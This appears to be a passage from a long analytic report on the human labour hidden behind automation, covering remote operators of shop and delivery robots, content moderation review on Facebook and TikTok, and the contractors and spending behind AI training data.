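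According to the same opening, around 60 people in Manila monitored and controlled robots in more than 300 shops around the clock. If 60 is the whole staff, each person works 40 hours a week, and each shop has one robot, about 14 people are on duty at a time, each handling about 21 robots. That is well below 50, which is probably the most an operator ever handles.

Twenty-one robots per person is close to the ratios for other machines: the 20 or more that Plus One's crew chief reports, the 15 to 20 cars per assistant at Cruise, and the 23 or so moving cars per agent at Waymo. But the amount of help can differ even when the ratios are similar, because a robotaxi agent answers questions in seconds, while a Manila operator may spend minutes standing a bottle upright by joystick.

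If the 60 people in the Manila office each worked 40 hours a week, they supplied roughly 8 hours per shop per week, or about 1.1 hours a day. In 2022, The Robot Report wrote that each robot could replace one to three hours of human labor a day. On these figures, the office's hours equaled between a third and slightly more than all of the hours the robots saved. The workers spent much of that time watching, and a company can add shops without adding watchers at the same rate, so the share may have fallen since. But if the 60 were only one shift, the office's hours would exceed even the three-hour saving.

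The most often quoted figure for the time the robot saves is incomplete because it does not subtract the time of remote operators. FamilyMart, the convenience-store chain, told J-CAST News, in *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026), that the robot cuts the time needed to restock drinks by about 70%, and that it will reach shops that want it from January 2027. The figure comes from trials in FamilyMart's own shops and covers the work of shop employees, who still have to load the storage shelf from which the robot takes its drinks. Even if the robot saved no hours overall, cheaper labor in Manila could make the arrangement worthwhile for the companies.

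### Has the help declined?

Telexistence says its robots need less human assistance as they gain experience, partly because each remote session yields training data, but the published numbers don't show a decline. When the robots launched in 2022, eeNews Europe's *Robot shelf stackers roll out in Japan* reported that they restocked drinks automatically more than 98% of the time, leaving less than 2% for people. Three years later, the reported figure was 4%. Telexistence's November 2026 announcement says that the robot does "most" of the work by itself and that operators help with things like drinks that have fallen over, but it gives no rate.

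Failures may have doubled, since the robots moved from a few shops to hundreds, with more kinds of drinks and more awkward shelves. But the company is at least as likely to have changed what it counts. Companies also tend to measure launch-day percentages under good conditions.

The only evidence from the shop floor is an anonymous online comment about the rollout, quoted in *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026). The commenter, who claimed to have worked with the robot, wrote that it "bugs out a lot" and that each time they had to use an iPad or call someone. The Robot Report had said in 2022 that remote staff would fix errors without involving the shop's employees. One anonymous comment can't establish how often the robots fail, but it suggests that shop employees also help them, which a count of remote sessions would leave out.

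### Sidewalk delivery robots

Sidewalk delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries at low speed. Starship, one of the largest companies running them, says its robots run autonomously more than 99% of the time, according to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*. Its competitor Serve Robotics aims to have remote operators drive less than 5% of its robots' miles.

Starship's figure is a claim about the present and Serve's is a goal. They also use different units, which matters because people take over in difficult places and so probably drive the robot slowly. If a robot is driven remotely for 5% of its miles, at half its usual speed, remote driving takes up 9.5% of its driving time. One constantly busy operator could serve about 10 such robots, compared with 100 robots that needed help 1% of the time.

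"Autonomously" may also include time when a person is watching. A robot that crosses a street by itself while an operator watches counts as autonomous, but it has that operator's full attention. Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability* draws on an interview with two executives of Coco Robotics, another delivery company, and quotes the line "Every autonomous vehicle company today has somebody watching." Waymo denies this about its own cars. Serve's chief executive says in All Global News' *Serve Robotics* that, in certain Los Angeles neighborhoods where the company considers its robots to be at Level 4, it turns off the remote video feed and the robots continue without oversight.

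If Serve operates this way, an average over all its miles would combine places where nobody watches the robots with places where somebody nearly always does. That average may be enough for investors, but a city deciding whether to allow the robots on a particular street would want the figure for that street.

Serve Robotics says in a prospectus that its results may depend on errors caused by "human supervisors, network connectivity or automation". The company sensibly treats its remote staff as a possible source of accidents as well as a safeguard against them. Securities filings are more informative than marketing in this respect, although the prospectus lists these risks without measuring them.

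A stopped delivery robot generally does more harm than a stopped warehouse arm and less than a stopped car. It does little harm beside a wall, but can do a good deal if it stops halfway across a street or blocks a wheelchair user's path. Sacra calls labor the main variable cost these companies have to cut. As with Waymo's request rate, outsiders could not tell whether Serve had reached its 5% target by making its robots drive better or by making them less ready to call an operator.

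### Humanoids in shops and homes

On November 2 and 3, 2026, the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot had six humanoid robots staff a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and livestreamed the shift. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings to customers and 147 coffees. Four of the six passed the company's assessment. The robot assigned to the shelves could not keep up with sales, and the cleaning robot went off its route and left the store after encountering a full trash can.

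A public trial that includes failures is more convincing than a percentage on a website. But the published report does not state whether people helped the robots during the shift, so readers cannot calculate an intervention rate from the 1,730 tasks. A full trash can is a good reason for a robot to stop and call someone, but the cleaning robot left the building instead.

Companies have some reason to keep quiet about remote operators. In *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures*, Chowdhury (2025) writes that Tesla drew heavy criticism in October 2024 for having people remotely operate its Optimus humanoids, which many observers took as an admission that the technology was immature. But Chowdhury also finds that remote operation is becoming more common across robotics.

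When the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025, it told buyers that a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. This is remote driving, which takes one person per robot for as long as the chore lasts, much as with Nieves's surgeon. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, an operator controlled it throughout. That early demonstration does not show how much help NEO needs in customers' homes now.

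A home robot can usually stop without harming anyone. But a person who helps it has to look through its cameras, so each request lets a stranger see into someone's bedroom or kitchen. 1X promised owners of its NEO robot control over when an operator could connect, so a NEO that needs help may have to wait for its owner's consent even when operators are free.

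## Which content moderation decisions still reach a person?

Software decides most moderation cases on social media platforms without human review. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of those removals involved no human review. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish such figures twice a year, so outsiders know more about moderation than about robotaxis. But the figures mostly cover posts that platforms took down, so outsiders can learn little from them about harmful posts that software left up without consulting a person. A shortage of human review would be hardest to notice among those posts.

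### From a score to a decision

A moderation system relies on a classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The system removes a post if the estimate is very high and leaves it up if the estimate is low. Posts in between, along with some that users report, go into a review queue, where they wait for a person's decision.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of 2025, describes two simpler tools that work alongside the classifier. Rate limits stop accounts from posting at the speed of a bot. Matching software recognizes copies of material that Facebook has already judged, so one human decision about a video can apply to thousands of later uploads.

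Facebook ranks its review queue by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. It does not publish the formula, but a simple version shows the effect. Suppose one post has a 40% chance of breaking a rule and will probably get 100,000 views, while an equally serious one has an 85% chance and will get 50. Multiplying chance by views gives 40,000 for the first post and about 43 for the second, so a reviewer would see the first soon and might never get to the second.

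Facebook can also demote a post, which means showing it to fewer people. It demoted about 285,000 posts in the EU as violent or graphic during those six months, and software made all of those decisions.

### How the number of reviewers sets the thresholds

Suppose a platform has 100 reviewers who each decide 400 cases a day, or 40,000 posts in total. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, so 60% of the posts that score 60% break a rule, and that 1,000 posts a day fall on each percentage point in the middle of the scale. The reviewers can then cover 40 points, for example every post that scores between 50% and 90%.

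If the platform halves its staff, the reviewers can cover only 20 points, and software must decide the other 20,000 posts. The platform can take those posts from either end of the range.

| Reviewers | Scores that people review | What software does with the other 20,000 posts | Added mistakes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 90% | Not applicable | None |
| 50 | 70% to 90% | Leaves up posts scoring 50% to 70% | About 12,000 violating posts stay up |
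| 50 | 50% to 70% | Removes posts scoring 70% to 90% | About 4,000 permitted posts come down |

The example unrealistically assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. As with picking robots, a longer handling time has the same effect as a smaller staff.

Removing more posts causes fewer mistakes here, but the people who posted them will notice and can appeal. The platform will look at a harmful post it left up again only if somebody reports it, and that report may also need a reviewer. A platform that wants to cut review costs therefore has some reason to leave posts up, unless regulators or advertisers press it to remove more.

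### Where language models now fit

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now uses large language models for much of the work in the middle band. These models can read the written rule alongside the post and return a decision, where a conventional classifier produces a score. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times, reports that they have replaced half of human review requests. Meta plans to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

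In the example above, a model that took nine in ten cases would leave people with 4,000 a day. The platform could then manage with 10 reviewers, or it could keep more and widen the band of posts it reviews, since a model can cheaply check doubtful posts that previously stayed up without review. People can therefore make fewer decisions without reducing scrutiny, unless the platform uses the whole saving to cut staff.

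Meta (2026) expects people to keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. AI models will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. In early tests, Meta's new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

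Meta's later figures are more modest. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which the company said its models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations, on average. These averages are a better guide than the March figure, which covered a single category that Meta chose to publicize, but they still aren't broken down by language. Comparisons like this will also become harder to interpret, because if models take the easy cases, the people who keep the hard ones will have a higher error rate even if their judgment is as good as before.

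Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may not decide users' complaints about its moderation solely by automated means. Facebook also has people review every formal notice that a post is illegal, except duplicates, which receive the original decision. It received about 654,000 of these notices from users in the first half of 2025, and roughly four in five led to no removal or restriction. A count of removals therefore excludes the human work of reviewing those notices.

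### What the EU figures count

Software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. The share varied widely by type of content, as these figures calculated from Meta's report show.

| Type of content | Posts removed | Share removed by software | Restorations as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
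| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% | 27% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16% |
| All types | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

Excluding spam, which makes up nearly half of the total, the automated share falls to 66%. People still made almost nine in ten removals for violence and incitement, presumably because nudity is easier for software to detect than the difference between a threat and a joke between friends.

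Removal figures don't show what share of all moderation decisions is automated, because they omit decisions to leave a post up. TikTok's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that about 6 million removals involved a person. The company reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, which works out to about 13 removals per moderator per working day. Moderators decide many more cases than that, so most of their decisions must be to leave a post up or take some action other than removal. Software also leaves up vast numbers of posts that no moderator ever sees.

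Counts of moderators can also mislead. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers of EU languages for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, plus about 4,600 people worldwide who review material, such as nudity, that requires no particular language. Of the EU-language reviewers, 3,045 worked in Spanish and 635 in German, although Facebook has more users in Germany than in Spain. Meta writes that its Spanish and Portuguese teams "provide global coverage", so many of these reviewers probably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America. Meta had three reviewers for Estonian and one for Maltese.

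The platforms do not label automation consistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million individual decisions they filed in a public EU database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labeled none of their individual decisions as fully automated. Anyone using only the database would conclude that a person took part in all of them.

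### How often is the software wrong?

Meta's main indicator is the automation overturn rate, the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, it was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. Meta also published rates for Facebook posts in 24 languages, and all are higher, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta does not explain the gap, but the combined rate also covers Instagram and probably other material that Meta rarely restores. The combined rate is badly misleading for someone who posts in Italian, where the rate is 23.1%.

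An overturn rate also depends on who complains. Facebook restored about 786,000 posts after 2.25 million complaints, which is 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of all the posts it removed. If every restoration corrected a mistake and every other removal was correct, the error rate would be about 3.3%. If uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones, it would be 35%. The actual rate is probably much closer to 3.3%, since people with a good case are more likely to complain. But a platform could lower its overturn rate simply by making appeals harder.

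Meta's global figure looks far better because it measures mistakes against everything people posted, almost all of which nobody would think of removing. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put total removals at less than 1% of content. If the true figures were close to both limits, about one removal in ten would be wrong.

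TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If the same rate held for the first half of 2026, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the EU during that period.

The European Commission says users across all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes out of court, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Users who go that far usually feel strongly that they are right, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary removals. But it suggests that the platforms' own appeals miss many mistakes.

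All of these figures concern decisions that somebody contested or checked. In its reporting template, the EU asks for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software caught, so calculating it requires an estimate of how many it missed. A sample of removed posts contains none of the missed ones, so a platform would have to pay people to check a random sample of the posts its software left alone.

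### When the reviewers went home in 2020

The best evidence of what human reviewers contribute comes from March 2020, when Facebook and YouTube sent most of their reviewers home because of Covid-19. Many could not do their usual work from home. With fewer reviewers available, the two companies' software behaved in roughly the two ways shown in the staffing example.

Facebook acted on 911,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first, according to its enforcement report. On Instagram, the number fell from 1.3 million to about 275,000. Facebook attributed the declines to having fewer reviewers and said it had prioritized the most harmful content. The Instagram figure returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter, when more reviewers were back at work, so it is unlikely that people had simply posted less.

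By contrast, YouTube removed more videos, 11.4 million in the second quarter compared with about 6.1 million in the first. The company said it had chosen to risk removing too much rather than too little. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

Despite the loss of reviewers, Facebook's actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in the same quarter, partly because it had extended its detection software to more languages. So the effect of losing reviewers depended on how well the software could handle each kind of content. The software of 2020 was much weaker than today's language models, and an overnight loss of staff is harder to manage than a planned reduction. The episode is therefore better evidence about the direction of the mistakes than about how many a platform would make now.

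Facebook has reviewers label samples of posts to estimate how much harmful content people see. With so few reviewers available, it also could not publish some of those estimates for the quarter.

### Facebook's hate speech cost controls

In 2019, even before Covid-19 forced it to do without reviewers in 2020, Facebook chose to use fewer of them for hate speech complaints to save money. Reviewing hate speech cost about $2 million a week, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in October 2021. About three-quarters of this went on reviewing complaints from users, and reviewers found that most of the posts users complained about were not hate speech.

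Facebook cut the hours reviewers spent on these complaints. It used software to ignore more complaints that seemed unlikely to be valid, and added steps to the reporting process, so users submitted fewer complaints. According to the newspaper, the changes also made Facebook's AI look more successful in its public statistics.

Suppose Facebook removes 100 hateful posts, 80 found by software and 20 through user complaints. The software's share is 80%. If Facebook then makes complaining harder, so that software still finds 80 but complaints lead to only 10 removals, the share rises to 89% although the software has not improved.

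According to another estimate in the documents, automated removals covered posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this figure left out other measures, such as showing hateful posts to fewer people. Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, wrote in a separate post that hate speech had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to about 5 in every 10,000 views. He added that Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid taking down posts that only looked like hate speech.

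Rosen's figure is reasonable evidence against the charge that Facebook's enforcement was collapsing. It measures what people saw, so Facebook could not improve it just by discouraging complaints. It does not show what the 2019 cuts did, because Facebook changed many other things in the following two years.

This is good evidence that the cost of human review led a company to send fewer cases to people. It is harder to say whether Facebook went too far, because the published accounts of the documents don't establish how many valid complaints the filter discarded or how many users gave up on the longer form. If most complaints are unfounded, filtering out the weakest ones is a sensible use of limited staff.

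### Fewer moderators in 2026

Meta and TikTok both have far fewer moderators for the EU than they used to. Social Media Today found that Meta's total fell by almost a quarter, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year. TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Its latest total of 3,738 is 41% lower, but 64 higher than in the second half of 2025, so the decline may have stopped for now.

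Some of the moderation work may have moved rather than disappeared. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers as TikTok and Meta turned to AI and relocated some of the work. Meta is also cutting back on outside contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The number of EU moderators falls by the same amount whether a language model takes over a job or a company moves it to a cheaper country outside the EU.

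TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, which its EU figures don't cover. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar says that moderators protect the public from what the software misses, including terrorism and child sexual exploitation. TikTok says automated technology removed more than 97% of the 188 million videos it took down worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, but that percentage, too, leaves out whatever the software missed.

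Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports their complaints that the new systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that users whose legitimate posts disappear have few ways to appeal. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025.

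That is about six times the earlier rate, but the group records a tiny fraction of Meta's decisions, and it may be hearing about more cases only because more people know of it. Meta's tests presumably cover many more decisions, but they come from the company that is saving money on reviewers, and results could be worse in smaller languages even if they improved on average.

Facebook's EU figures leave it unclear whether the loss of reviewers has weakened enforcement. The first signs should appear where software does least. Social Media Today reports that the figures for bullying and harassment, where people made 85% of removals in early 2025, fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But the figures for spam, which software removes almost entirely by itself, fell by about 27%. Something other than staffing must explain most of the fall in the spam figures,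 and it may also explain the fall in those for bullying. It is also unclear whether the figures count users' complaints or Facebook's own removals.

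## How much human work goes into training and testing AI models?

AI developers pay people, mostly contractors, to produce and check the data their models learn from. Two of the largest suppliers of this labor, Surge AI and Mercor, together took in about $1.8 billion in 2025. Nobody has a reliable count of the workers. The economics of data work are very different from those of robotaxi assistance, because a data worker's answer can affect everything a model does afterward, rather than helping a single car.

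### The main tasks

Labeling is the oldest task. A worker draws a box around a cyclist in a camera image, or marks a social media post as a threat or a joke.

Language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of existing text, which makes them fluent but not especially useful. Workers then write the answers a good assistant would give to questions such as whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, and further training makes the model's answers more like theirs.

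Workers can rank answers faster than they can write them. The model produces two answers, A and B, and a worker picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers. In the usual method, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

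Once a model answers ordinary questions well, developers need harder ones. A lawyer might invent a dispute over a lease and write a rubric, a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* describes contractors in software engineering, law and medicine who rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach.

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people try to make the model misbehave, for instance by disguising a request for help with a crime as fiction. When a trick works, the developer can use it as a training example and as a test for the next version.

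Some of these tasks yield more training per hour of human work than others. A box drawn around a cyclist provides one example, but a model can attempt a problem with a good rubric thousands of times while software grades its answers. This is one reason developers will pay far more for an hour of a lawyer's time than for an hour of drawing boxes.

### Paying once and paying every time

A developer pays for a label once but pays for live help every time the system asks for it. If the labeled data costs *F*, the system handles *N* cases, and it asks for help in a share *p* of them at a cost of *c* per request, the human cost per case is *F*/*N* + *p* × *c*. The first term shrinks as the system handles more cases, but the second shrinks only if the system asks less often or each request costs less.

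Work that helps a car on the road can also help train the system. The path plans that Motional's agents review can become training data for its whole fleet, according to the letters that open with Interiano's. For example, an agent who approves a route around a delivery van helps that car immediately and may later help many others. A wrong approval could also affect other cars, unless someone checks the plans before training.

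Whether such data pays for itself depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Suppose each request costs 25 cents of an agent's time, and a company spends $100,000 on data that prevents one request every 100 miles. The company saves $2,500 per million miles, so it recovers the $100,000 after 40 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, covers that distance in 10 weeks. A fleet that drives 40,000 miles a week needs 19 years, so a small company may do better to keep answering the requests.

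Some of this work has to be repeated. Roads change, so self-driving systems need new data. A new model also makes different mistakes from the old one, so rankings of the old model's answers become less useful. Developers therefore keep buying data, but the amount they need does not rise automatically with each additional user.

### How much do developers spend?

The three best-known suppliers, Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, are private companies, so their revenue figures come from leaks, founders' statements and outside estimates. People often confuse revenue, which is what a company took in over a period, with annualized revenue, which is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The annualized figure is much larger for a company that is growing fast.

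| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million in revenue; $1.5 billion annualized at year-end | No figure | No figure |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | No figure |
| Mercor | $35 million annualized at year-end | About $360 million in revenue; $760 million annualized at year-end | $614 million in revenue in the first half; $3 billion annualized in October |

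Mercor's revenue figures are the best supported. The Information saw financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The annualized figures are estimates by the research firm Sacra, and the $3 billion is an annual rate, not Mercor's revenue for 2026.

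Mercor passes about two-thirds of its gross revenue on to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Gross revenue is therefore a fair measure of what customers spend, but it overstates what Mercor keeps.

TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates $1.5 billion annualized at the end of that year. The figures could both be right if sales rose steeply during 2024.

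Surge's figures have weaker sourcing. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) repeats the $1.2 billion figure from *Forbes*, and the $1.4 billion figure for 2025 comes from a single profile, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). Surge grew without outside investors, so there are fewer documents that could leak.

If Scale earned as much in 2025 as in 2024, the three companies together took in about $2.6 billion that year. OpenAI alone spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The three suppliers' sales to all their customers came to about 14% of what OpenAI spent. Hired data labor is a minor expense compared with computing power and engineers' salaries.

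The total leaves out smaller suppliers and work that developers do themselves, some of it on a large scale. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted engineers to label data in the unit, which has 6,500 people. It is unclear how many of them label data or for how long, but their salaries would not appear in any supplier's revenue. Meta also collected data from its employees to train AI, but paused the program because of privacy complaints (*'Watching Really Smart People'*, International Business Times UK, 2026).

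### How many people do this work?

Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says the company works with more than one million contractors. Sacra's *Surge AI* puts the number at about 50,000. The two figures probably cover different groups, such as everyone who has ever signed up and only those who work regularly.

Mercor's count is larger still. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. This is hard to take literally given the company's revenue. At the October rate of $3 billion a year, contractors would receive about $2 billion, or $400 each a year if five million people shared it equally. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise the same amount for a single hour of an attorney's work, which is the top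 of the market.

Hours worked are a better measure of this labor than the number of workers. If Mercor's contractors earn an average of $50 an hour, which is a guess, $2 billion buys 40 million hours a year, or about 19,000 full-time jobs. At $100 an hour, both figures would be half as large. Most of the five million must do little or no work, though hundreds of thousands may still do some.

No official statistics on data workers appear to exist. Adding up the companies' own counts would give a misleading total, because one person can register with several platforms and be counted by each.

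### What if developers paid for the text?

These figures also exclude the people who wrote most of what language models read. Developers collected books, articles, code and forum posts from the web, mostly without paying anyone. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write that much text from scratch, and argues that paying the people who wrote the training text should be the largest expense in making a model.

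Researchers studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, writing costs about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.14 billion per trillion words. They compared the cost of writing each model's training text with an estimate of what it cost to train the model, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

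For every model, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training. Kandpal and Raffel summarize the range as 10 to 1,000 times, but their estimate for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, is 6,000 times.

The assumed wages and writing speed are deliberately low. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce. More realistic assumptions would make the gap much larger.

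But these cautious assumptions do not help if the cost of rewriting the text is the wrong measure of what developers owe. People had already written the text for other reasons, and many developers use much of the same text. If ten developers split a $20 billion bill equally, each would owe $2 billion. Developers would also buy less text if they had to pay by the word. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models lost little quality when they trained on the same text four times.

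Kandpal and Raffel also discuss the moral objection that an engineer who learns a programming language partly from a blog post, and earns a promotion as a result, does not owe the blogger a share of the raise. The comparison is reasonable for one reader and one post, but less convincing for a company that copies trillions of words and sells a product that may compete with the people who wrote them. Kandpal and Raffel concede that compulsory payment could leave the field to the richest companies, because even at their low rates the text would cost three of the ten developers they examined more than a year's revenue.

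The calculation is good evidence that models depend on a vast amount of unpaid writing, but much weaker evidence of what a fair payment would be. It does not cover the pay of hired data workers.

### From cheap labels to experts

Scale grew by supplying large pools of general workers to label images and text. According to Sacra, the leading developers now want smaller groups of verified experts for reasoning and safety work. Surge had focused on quality early, charging two to five times Scale's rates, according to TBPN Digest. The change makes sense because an untrained worker can spot a cyclist the software missed but usually can't find a subtle error in a legal argument.

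Scale's recent history seems to confirm the shift. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* found labelers who reported having less work and were leaving the platform. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves the leading AI developers.

However, Scale also lost work because Meta invested $14.3 billion in it in June 2025, and Meta's competitors did not want a company tied to Meta handling their unreleased models. OpenAI and Google began to withdraw. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Much of the lost work probably went to Scale's rivals. Scale is now turning to business software. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) expects this software to overtake Scale's data business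 within 18 months, which could happen even if the data business stopped shrinking.

### When models do the labeling

Software can replace some human judgments. One model can grade another's answers against a rubric written by a lawyer, or a program can run code and check the result. People still write the rubric, and they need to check a sample of the grades because the grading model may miss the same errors that the other model makes.

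Developers also build simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, where a model practices a task and software checks whether it succeeded. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect these to replace part of the human feedback. Mercor has bought Deeptune, a company that builds them. Deeptune's staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. That is still a lot of human work, but it happens earlier in the process, and a model can practice in the finished environment as often as its developer likes.

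Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. The comparison presumably leaves out what it pays contractors.

### Operators who teach robots

Training data is harder to find for robots than for chatbots, because the web contains trillions of words but hardly any recordings of how a hand should move to pick up a cup. One solution is to have people operate robots remotely. An operator moves a pair of controllers, the robot copies the movements, and a computer records the camera images and the joint movements. The robot's software then learns to produce similar movements from similar images.

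An hour of demonstrations takes at least an hour of someone's time, plus time to put objects such as cups back in place. Recording 10,000 hours would take five people a year at 2,000 hours each, even if every recording were usable. No industry-wide estimate of these hours appears to be public.

Live help also produces recordings, such as when the Manila operators recover fallen bottles for Telexistence. These recordings are especially useful for training because they show the situations in which the robot fails. They are less useful for teaching a new chore, which operators have to demonstrate from the beginning.

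An hour of remote driving may therefore mean that a robot cannot do the job, or that its maker is paying for operators now in order to need fewer later. Only the trend in human help per task, over months or years, would distinguish the two.

### Does the work disappear as models improve?

Spending on human data has risen even though models have improved enormously, which suggests that better models don't need less of it. Mercor's annualized revenue in October 2026 was higher than that of all three companies combined at the end of 2024. Mercor took some of this business from Scale, but that can't explain revenue above the combined total. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia and seek Chinese customers.

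However, OpenAI forecast that its spending on training data would fall from $500 million a year to $200 million toward the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast looks out of date, since it put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion and the company took in about $13 billion. Spending on training data can also include licenses for text, so the figure may not measure labor well.

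Better models also create some work, because once every model passes a test, the test no longer shows which model is better and someone has to write a harder one. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that public tests that models have not yet mastered cover only 924 of 18,797 job tasks. Although Mercor sells such tests and so has an interest in finding gaps, and the map leaves out developers' private tests, there are clearly many left to write.

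But spending can rise while the number of hours worked falls. If spending triples while average pay rises from $15 to $100 an hour, hours fall by 55%. Something like this may have happened as experts such as lawyers replaced general labelers, and no published figure rules it out.

Mercor's forecasts suggest that contractors will get a smaller share of its revenue, even though Foody writes that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. At most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue would then go to contractors, down from about 67. Their total pay would still rise if Mercor's revenue grew by more than about half, which would take only a few months at its recent pace.

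## When has human work been sold as automation?

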